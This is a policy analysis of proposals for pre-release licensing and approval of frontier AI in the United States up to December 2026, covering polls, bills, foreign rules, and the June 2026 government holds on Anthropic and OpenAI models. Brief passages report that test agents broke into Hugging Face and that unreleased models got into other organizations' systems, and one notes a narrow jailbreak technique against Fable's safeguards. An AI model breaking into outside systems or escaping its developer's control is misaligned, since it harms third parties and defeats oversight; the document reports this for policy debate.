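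Others ask for licenses because they distrust the companies. In October 2026, after Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, an opinion writer in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued that self-regulation is "tantamount today to no regulation". The writer wants Congress to let frontier developers sell shares to the public only if they have a federal license, which would require independent evaluation before deployment and an enforceable power to pause training or release.

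The writer thinks that limiting shareholders' losses to what they have invested is justified only if the law can compensate victims in some other way, such as through insurance. Nobody can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them, so the writer concludes that the rules have to prevent it. This is a good argument for prevention, but it doesn't show that step 4 is necessary, since a power to block might also work if the government learned of the danger in time. Because the license is tied to a share sale, a developer that stayed private might also escape it. The writer would extend the requirement only to companies that are already public, such as Microsoft and Meta.

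Support also came from the right in May 2026, when more than 60 allies of President Trump wrote to him urging pre-release testing and approval, according to Fortune (2026). The Fortune commentator who described the letter disagreed with it, arguing that such rules focus on how companies build a system and how it performs in tests, and neglect what it does in the real world. Marcus had already proposed one way to address this concern in 2023, when he called for review before release and monitoring and recalls afterward.

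The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, distrusts the president more than it distrusts the companies. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the center published in August 2026, Adam Conner uses "licensing" as an accusation. He warns that a president with sole control over releases could favor a company in which his family had invested, or give one party early access to a model before an election.

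Conner writes that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This proposal belongs on step 3 and would work much like an emergency order. Developers could still release most models without asking permission.

His objection applies more strongly to approval regulation, because officials could hold back a disfavored company's model just by delaying their decision. ControlAI partly addresses this by proposing to put the agency under a panel of commissioners with staggered terms, divided almost equally between the parties. The protection would depend on whether a president could remove commissioners who resisted him. The writer in Common Dreams also insists that an administration must not use licenses to extract favors, such as unrestricted military access to models.

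### What do polls find?

Most Americans favor some kind of check on AI before release, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 adults between January 26 and 30, 2023, and asked whether they would favor a federal agency to regulate the use of AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". Overall, 55 percent were in favor and 41 percent were against. Among Democrats, 70 percent were in favor, compared with 36 percent of Republicans.

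Anderljung and colleagues describe a poll from January 2022 with 52 percent support for "pre-approval of certain AI systems". The release they cite is Monmouth's, so they seem to have the year and the figure wrong. They also make the question sound more specific than it was. The question mentioned the FDA's approval of drugs but did not specify that AI companies would have to wait for permission.

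In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked a very similar question online on April 14, 2023, for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. They surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated support at 70 percent and opposition at 21 percent. The 15-point gap between the polls may reflect the different ways they reached people, or Monmouth's margin of error of almost six points. Opinion may also have shifted between the polls, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the public argument over a pause began. The questions were too similar for wording to easily explain the gap.

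Elsey and Moss discuss a third result, a November 2022 Harris-MITRE poll of 2,050 adults in which 82 percent supported government regulation of AI. Wording probably matters more here, because "regulation" can mean anything from a disclosure rule to a license, whereas Monmouth's question mentioned a federal agency and made a comparison with the FDA. Elsey and Moss also cautioned, about their own results, that people may produce "pseudo-opinions" on a complicated subject they have seldom thought about, and 72 percent of their sample worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

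Later polls included more direct questions about tests and releases. The table draws on the University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The AI Policy Institute advocates stronger AI rules, which is a reason to read its questions closely.

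| Poll | What people were asked to support | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, July 30 to August 7, 2025, 1,202 adults | A government test that AI programs making important decisions about people must pass before use | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10 to 11, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Government safety testing of AI models, after arguments for and against | 59% |
| Same poll | A formal safety review for advanced models, after arguments for and against | 65% |
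| Same poll | Required review before release, where the alternative was voluntary review | 65% |
| Same poll | A formal review before wide release, after a comparison with new drugs, where the alternative was light-touch oversight | 68% |
| Verasight, June 18 to 19, 2026, 1,690 adults | Review by independent evaluators before deployment | 89% |
| Same poll | Letting the federal government stop a release after someone has found the system to be risky | 80% |

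Only the Maryland question clearly describes approval, since a program would have to pass before anyone could use it. But it was about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, so we can learn little from it about frontier models. The AI Policy Institute's questions are about frontier models, but their wording would let a company submit a model for "review", get a bad result and release it anyway. Some respondents surely assumed that the government could block the release, but we can't tell how many.

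Verasight asked about the power to block a system, and support was nine points lower than for independent review. The wording still made the power easy to support, because respondents had to imagine a system already found to be risky. An approval scheme would also hold back a model when the evidence was unclear or the regulator was behind schedule, and its drawbacks are greatest in those cases.

Support tends to be lower when a poll gives arguments on both sides. The AI Policy Institute told its respondents that government testing might slow American AI development and give officials too much influence over private companies, and 59 percent still supported it. When the same respondents were asked, without any counterargument, whether they agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, 86 percent agreed. People often agree with an appealing statement when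 nobody mentions its drawbacks, but the two questions cover different policies, so the missing counterargument can't explain the whole gap.

The alternative offered can matter even more. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research had proved the new systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The ban was described the same way both times, so its supporters and opponents could each truthfully cite one of these results.

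People's answers also seem to depend on which party would be in charge. In the 2024 University of Maryland survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans favored the government test, according to The Fulcrum. A year later, with a Republican in the White House, the university found 81 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans in favor, while overall support barely changed. Shifts of this size within each party could partly be noise, but we would expect them if people trust a test more when their own party runs it.

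Americans show more support for safety testing of AI than for government control of it. Gallup found that 72 percent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, while 54 percent thought the government should make the rules for AI companies. Bevan (2026) reports in *To AI or Not To AI?* that a Fox News poll published in early 2026 found that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many of these voters presumably still want a review before release. They might prefer that outside experts run the tests, although someone would still need the legal power to act on a bad result.

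## Which lawmakers and governments have proposed it?

American senators from both parties proposed licenses for frontier models in 2023 and 2024. Most federal bills since then would place lighter demands on developers, such as taking part in government testing or keeping the ability to shut a model down, but two bills from late 2026 again propose control before release. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Among other governments, China's comes closest to requiring approval, mainly to control what chatbots say.

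### Licensing and review, 2023 to 2025

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman ask for a licensing agency in May 2023. That September they published a short framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting harmful incidents.

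The framework belongs on step 4, but it has the same gap as Altman's proposal. A company would need a testing program, but the senators didn't say that anyone would judge the results for a particular model. They went further than Altman by naming GPT-4, which was already on sale, as an example of a model that would need a license. They never turned the framework into a bill.

Four other senators made a narrower and stricter proposal in April 2024. Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine sent it in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Their proposal addressed only the extreme dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. A developer would need a license before releasing a frontier model, and the license would depend on an evaluation of the model's safeguards against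 those dangers. A riskier model might get a license only for a limited release.

This is approval regulation in the strict sense, and probably the clearest example members of Congress had produced by then. In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned it into a bill, S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. A new office in the Commerce Department would review the most powerful models before deployment and could block deployment, which puts the bill on step 4 or just short of it. But the senators can't have expected it to pass, because they introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, when all unfinished bills lapse, and Romney was about to retire.

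Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal in September 2025, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a program at the Department of Energy to gather evidence on dangers such as loss of control. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit information to the program and could not deploy a system until they complied with its requirements, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

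A developer could comply with the bill by taking part and handing over the information, however badly its model performed. The bill therefore belongs on step 2, even though it sounds like approval and has an unusually firm penalty for not taking part. Hawley said the bill was meant to ensure that Congress and the public "can be better informed about potential risks." The Energy secretary would also send Congress yearly recommendations on federal oversight, which could later have led to a license requirement.

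### Emergency and blocking powers in 2026

The main House proposal of 2026 began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4 with two more members from each party, days after President Trump ordered voluntary reviews of new models. The draft would require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This requirement belongs on step 1.

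Most of the early opposition concerned preemption. For three years, the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

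On July 23 the same six members introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements for risk frameworks, outside audits and incident reports belong on steps 1 and 2. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power puts part of the bill on step 3. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), praises transparency and independent evaluation at length but doesn't mention the power to suspend a model.

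Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the break-in as a reason to act. The break-in gave lawmakers a real example of lost control. It also drew attention to shutting systems down, because the model was still unreleased and a check at release could not have stopped it.

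Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. These emergency orders put the bill on step 3.

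The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors may well have drafted it with other accidents in mind.

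In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a bill that would go further. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that their draft would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal belongs on step 3.

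Cruz is an unexpected sponsor of a power to block, since he had invited witnesses at the May 2025 hearing to condemn "prior approval", but the two positions are compatible because a power to block is not a requirement for prior approval. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

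LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, largely prompted the talks, according to people who knew of them. The resignation was probably not the only cause. Stan writes that Cruz had scheduled a committee vote before the August recess and then canceled it to work on child safety, so the committee was already planning to act on AI that summer.

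The negotiators never published the text of their bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said that the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. By November he was speaking of common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

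### The return of permission before release

Two bills from late 2026 would again require a government decision before a company can go ahead, though their sponsors have very little else in common.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September (H.R. 10538 in the House). Crowell & Moring report that it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. The agency would then grant permits to work on "advanced" AI and could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

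A permit to develop such systems belongs on step 4. Sanders and Casar's bill resembles ControlAI's plan in that it combines permits with a ban above a certain level. The bill would leave the agency much discretion, so it is approval regulation in the strict sense only to the extent that the agency ties its permits to tests.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, access to a powerful model before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

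That last rule keeps the bill on step 3, along with the American drug law of 1938. The bill is still much closer to approval than the FRONTIER Act, because the government would examine every covered model in advance and wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Gottheimer defends the bill on national security grounds. He argues that voluntary testing isn't enough, and that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government.

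### Where the bills stood after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

| Date | Proposal | Main sponsors | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
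|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Licensing framework | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | 4 | Never became a bill |
| April 2024 | Letter on extreme risks | Romney (R), Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), King (I) | 4 | Became S. 5616 |
| December 2024 | S. 5616 | The same four and Hassan (D) | 4, or just short of it | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| September 2025 | S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 2 | Not passed |
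| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 1 | A draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 1 and 2, with an emergency order (3) | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | 3 | In committee in late November |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | 3 | No published text |
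| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 4, with a ban | Not passed |
| November 2026 | American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | 3, close to 4 | Not passed |

The FRONTIER Act has gained support but made little progress. House leaders sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, up from five. Trahan is now revising it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

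On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu, who sponsors the Kill Switch Act, as chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He wants to pass the bill before the new Congress meets, but as of November 26 it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

Even if Democrats win both chambers, most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that these limits will favor bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts. It also finds that Democrats disagree about licensing, and that one idea under discussion is a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank's. Like the Blumenthal–Hawley license, such a charter need not depend on tests of any particular model.

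*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the presidential veto to stop heavy-handed bills and warns that officials could use a broad power over models to punish companies they dislike. It would accept a narrower power that had a clear threshold of harm and required the government to make its case to a judge. Democrats who distrust this administration might well agree, which makes it harder to win support from both parties for approval regulation while Trump is in office.

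### Did lawmakers trade approval away?

Proposals in 2023 were mainly for licensing, those in 2024 and 2025 were mainly for review before release, and those in 2026 were mostly for emergency or blocking powers. The Sanders–Casar and Gottheimer–Lawler bills don't fit this pattern neatly, but neither has become the main proposal in Congress. In December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed the leading ideas as safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency and kill switches, and did not include licensing.

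Some evidence suggests that lawmakers settled for less in order to pass a bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" and said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass" and become law. The bill also contains a bargain in which Democrats would get federal oversight of frontier models and companies would get a single national standard instead of many state ones.

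But there is little sign that the bill's sponsors ever sought an approval requirement that they could trade away. Their June draft didn't include a license either. Trahan may now proceed without her Republican partner, and the changes Politico describes would strengthen the bill in several ways without adding a duty to get permission. Her rewrite is useful but imperfect evidence of what the sponsors wanted, because she still needs Republican votes in the Senate and, unless Congress overrides a veto, Trump's signature.

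Other Democrats who were free to propose what they wanted have made similar choices. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include independent audits before release. According to the National Law Review, her plan would require an audit but not the government's permission. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a seat in the House, proposes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

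Hawley and Blumenthal are the clearest case of weakening support. They proposed licensing in 2023 but only an evaluation program in 2025. By then, the White House was warning that regulation would hold back innovation, and the companies had stopped asking for licensing. The senators may have chosen a milder bill because it was more likely to pass, or they may have decided that the government had to learn how to test models before it could license them. The bill is consistent with both explanations, but Hawley's remark about keeping Congress informed suggests the second. He has since joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, so it relies on courts to act after the harm is done.

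So approval seems to have lost support more than it was bargained away. The early advocates either left or lowered their demands, and the main House bill was based on disclosure and audits from the start. Congress has passed nothing in return, so no bargain was completed. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation, and the Associated Press reported much the same in December.

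### Other governments

In June 2023, when Britain's Labour Party was in opposition, its digital policy spokeswoman, Lucy Powell, said that developers should need a license to work on advanced AI, comparing this to the rules for medicines and nuclear power. Labour won the 2024 election on a milder promise of "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, which a disclosure law could satisfy. In office it repeatedly put off introducing a bill. An opposition party risks little by calling for licenses, as does a company whose products are still below the threshold for needing one.

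The European Union can restrict models but doesn't require developers to get approval before launching them. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the union's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand that a developer restrict a model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. These powers belong on step 3, and the duty to evaluate the most powerful models belongs on step 2. The prospect of a recall may persuade a developer to consult officials before launch.

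China has gone further in practice. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This is formally a filing, but companies generally wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept it before launching a service publicly, so it works much like step 4. The regulator had accepted more than 300 filings by the end of 2024.

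Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive models under China's assessment rules, and supporters of approval could cite this as evidence that a government can review many AI services without stopping their development. But the Chinese assessments deal largely with forbidden content, including political content, and an official can check a chatbot's answers to a list of questions fairly easily. Finding out whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon is much harder, and most American proposals address these dangers. The Chinese rules also apply only to services for the public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without an assessment.

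On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Google's Gemini chatbot had recently angered officials with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Entrepreneurs and investors objected strongly, and a minister soon said that startups were exempt. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable models. The first version had not set out any tests for a model to pass, so companies could not know what evidence would be enough.

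## What happened when the US government began holding back models in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for 18 days, and the White House got OpenAI to limit the launch of another model to about 20 customers. No statute required permission to release a model, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. Critics call the result licensing in all but name. That fairly describes OpenAI's launch, but the government had much weaker legal authority than a licensing law would give it. Two proposals made since then would limit the government to one legal way of stopping a model.

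### The order and the export controls

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually capable at hacking. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some administration officials publicly likened their plans for such models to an "FDA for AI". But both the May draft of the executive order and the final version ruled out mandatory licensing.

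Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

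The disclaimer provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, so it doesn't rule out a license requirement based on some other law. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

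Officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter contained no specifics, and the company received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had reason to play the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check its account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

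Commerce often sends private "is-informed" letters telling a company that it needs a license for certain exports, such as chips bound for China, but the legal basis for Lutnick's letter was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power to control remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. The letter also relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence that is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners.

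On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release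 but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

OpenAI cooperated reluctantly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It called the arrangement a short-term step toward wider availability and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

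CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which the company made many changes. The public launch followed on July 9.

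### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the rest of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access.

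Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from various parts of the administration would share the review work. The framework excludes open-weight models, which is strange because nobody can recall them after release.

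A month later the definition was no clearer. Someone quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on September 9 described it as the government telling developers that they would know when they were making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". That day, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they argued that the review process "must be public". The White House still hadn't published the framework the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

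By December the administration's public efforts had moved to outside audits. On December 3 officials met six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had signed an AI accord with the administration. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments resemble step 1. They don't give the government power to hold back a model, but they leave in place the export controls it used in June.

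### Was this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that Trump took control of frontier model releases without authority from Congress by deciding which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the steps together amount to one.

Neither company's experience was approval regulation by itself. Commerce imposed a legally binding license requirement on Anthropic, but only after the models were already on sale, which makes it a suspension (step 3). OpenAI's process was more like drug approval, with government tests before a wide release, but no law prevented it from launching anyway. OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

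Conner connects the two cases by arguing that what happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. The best evidence for this is Kessler's answer when a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. A company that hears this from the head of the export-control bureau will probably treat a request as an instruction. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a milder explanation from someone familiar with the talks, who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

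Conner is right about the pressure, but he overstates the case when he calls it a licensing "system". His evidence is two companies' releases within a single month, and he wrote within weeks of the framework's completion. The government's legal power to block a release was uncertain at best, though the pressure worked like step 4 for a developer that believed the threat. It is hard to know how many later releases have worked the same way, because the government and the companies negotiate in private.

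The government may have had a good reason to act, even if it used a bad procedure. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern.

### What a lawful approval process would have added

The U.S. Code lists what an American drug company's application must contain. AI developers have no equivalent, because the threshold for a covered model is classified and the framework is unpublished. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed hacking test could help hackers. But the government could have kept its tests secret and still disclosed which abilities worried it and who would make the decision.

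Anthropic also had no written explanation to respond to, and a company that doesn't know what would lift a restriction can do little except negotiate. On June 18, four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether other public models had the same capability, and what it would take to lift the restriction.

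There was also no deadline for a decision, such as the FDA's 180 days for a new drug. Commerce could have kept its restriction in place for 18 days or 18 months. The order's 30-day limit applies only to how early the government gets access, and the order does not settle what happens if officials still have doubts when the time runs out.

Finally, neither company had a clear way to appeal within the government. In an August letter, five Democratic senators were still asking the administration whether affected companies would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to have a decision reconsidered (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, did sue to overturn the directive.

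Even the checks inside the government were weak. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Commerce could therefore impose the license requirement more easily than it could normally grant a license.

### Two attempts to create a single route

Five weeks after signing the letter to Lutnick, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its provisions for emergency orders include much of what he had found missing. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless Commerce renewed it based on a new finding. Each order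 would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

The bill would also make this the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the clause might not have prevented the June letter. The bill defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Lutnick had cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could cite the same danger, argue that it was not an imminent catastrophic risk, and use export controls again.

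Anthropic's draft bill is broader on this point. According to CNA's summary of the Politico report, it would bar every federal body except Commerce from suspending a model's development, internal use or deployment, apparently whatever the reason. But it was Commerce that acted in June, so the need to persuade a judge would have protected Anthropic more than that ban. Even then, government lawyers could argue that an export license is not a suspension, since the June letter formally restricted only foreigners and Anthropic itself turned the models off.

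Neither clause directly addresses what happened with OpenAI, which agreed to a request from White House officials. Congress can't easily stop officials from making such requests. A law could make them easier to refuse, but only if it also limited the export controls that made refusal risky.

### Who wants a law, and who would rather not have one?

Anthropic wants a statute for much the same reason as Conner, who does not trust a president to have sole control over releases. On the day the government held back Anthropic's models, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

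The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, also called for a statute. They were at least as worried about losing customers as about abuse of power. They argued that companies and allies may choose Chinese models if American ones can be withdrawn overnight. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. That is weak evidence by itself, but a hospital or a bank would understandably want a model that nobody could switch off without warning.

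Some calls for oversight that summer aimed to restrain the executive, but Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the administration to see more of companies' unreleased models. In a letter on August 5, he urged the Treasury secretary to consider more federal oversight of such models after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organizations' systems (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

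Conner, Anthropic, the five senators and even the Cato Institute stop short of the opposite lesson, that the government has shown it can't be trusted with such a power and should have none. Kessler came closest to opposing new rules when he told a Republican congressman that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he was answering a broader question about his bureau's work, and he was also defending the power he had just used and expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

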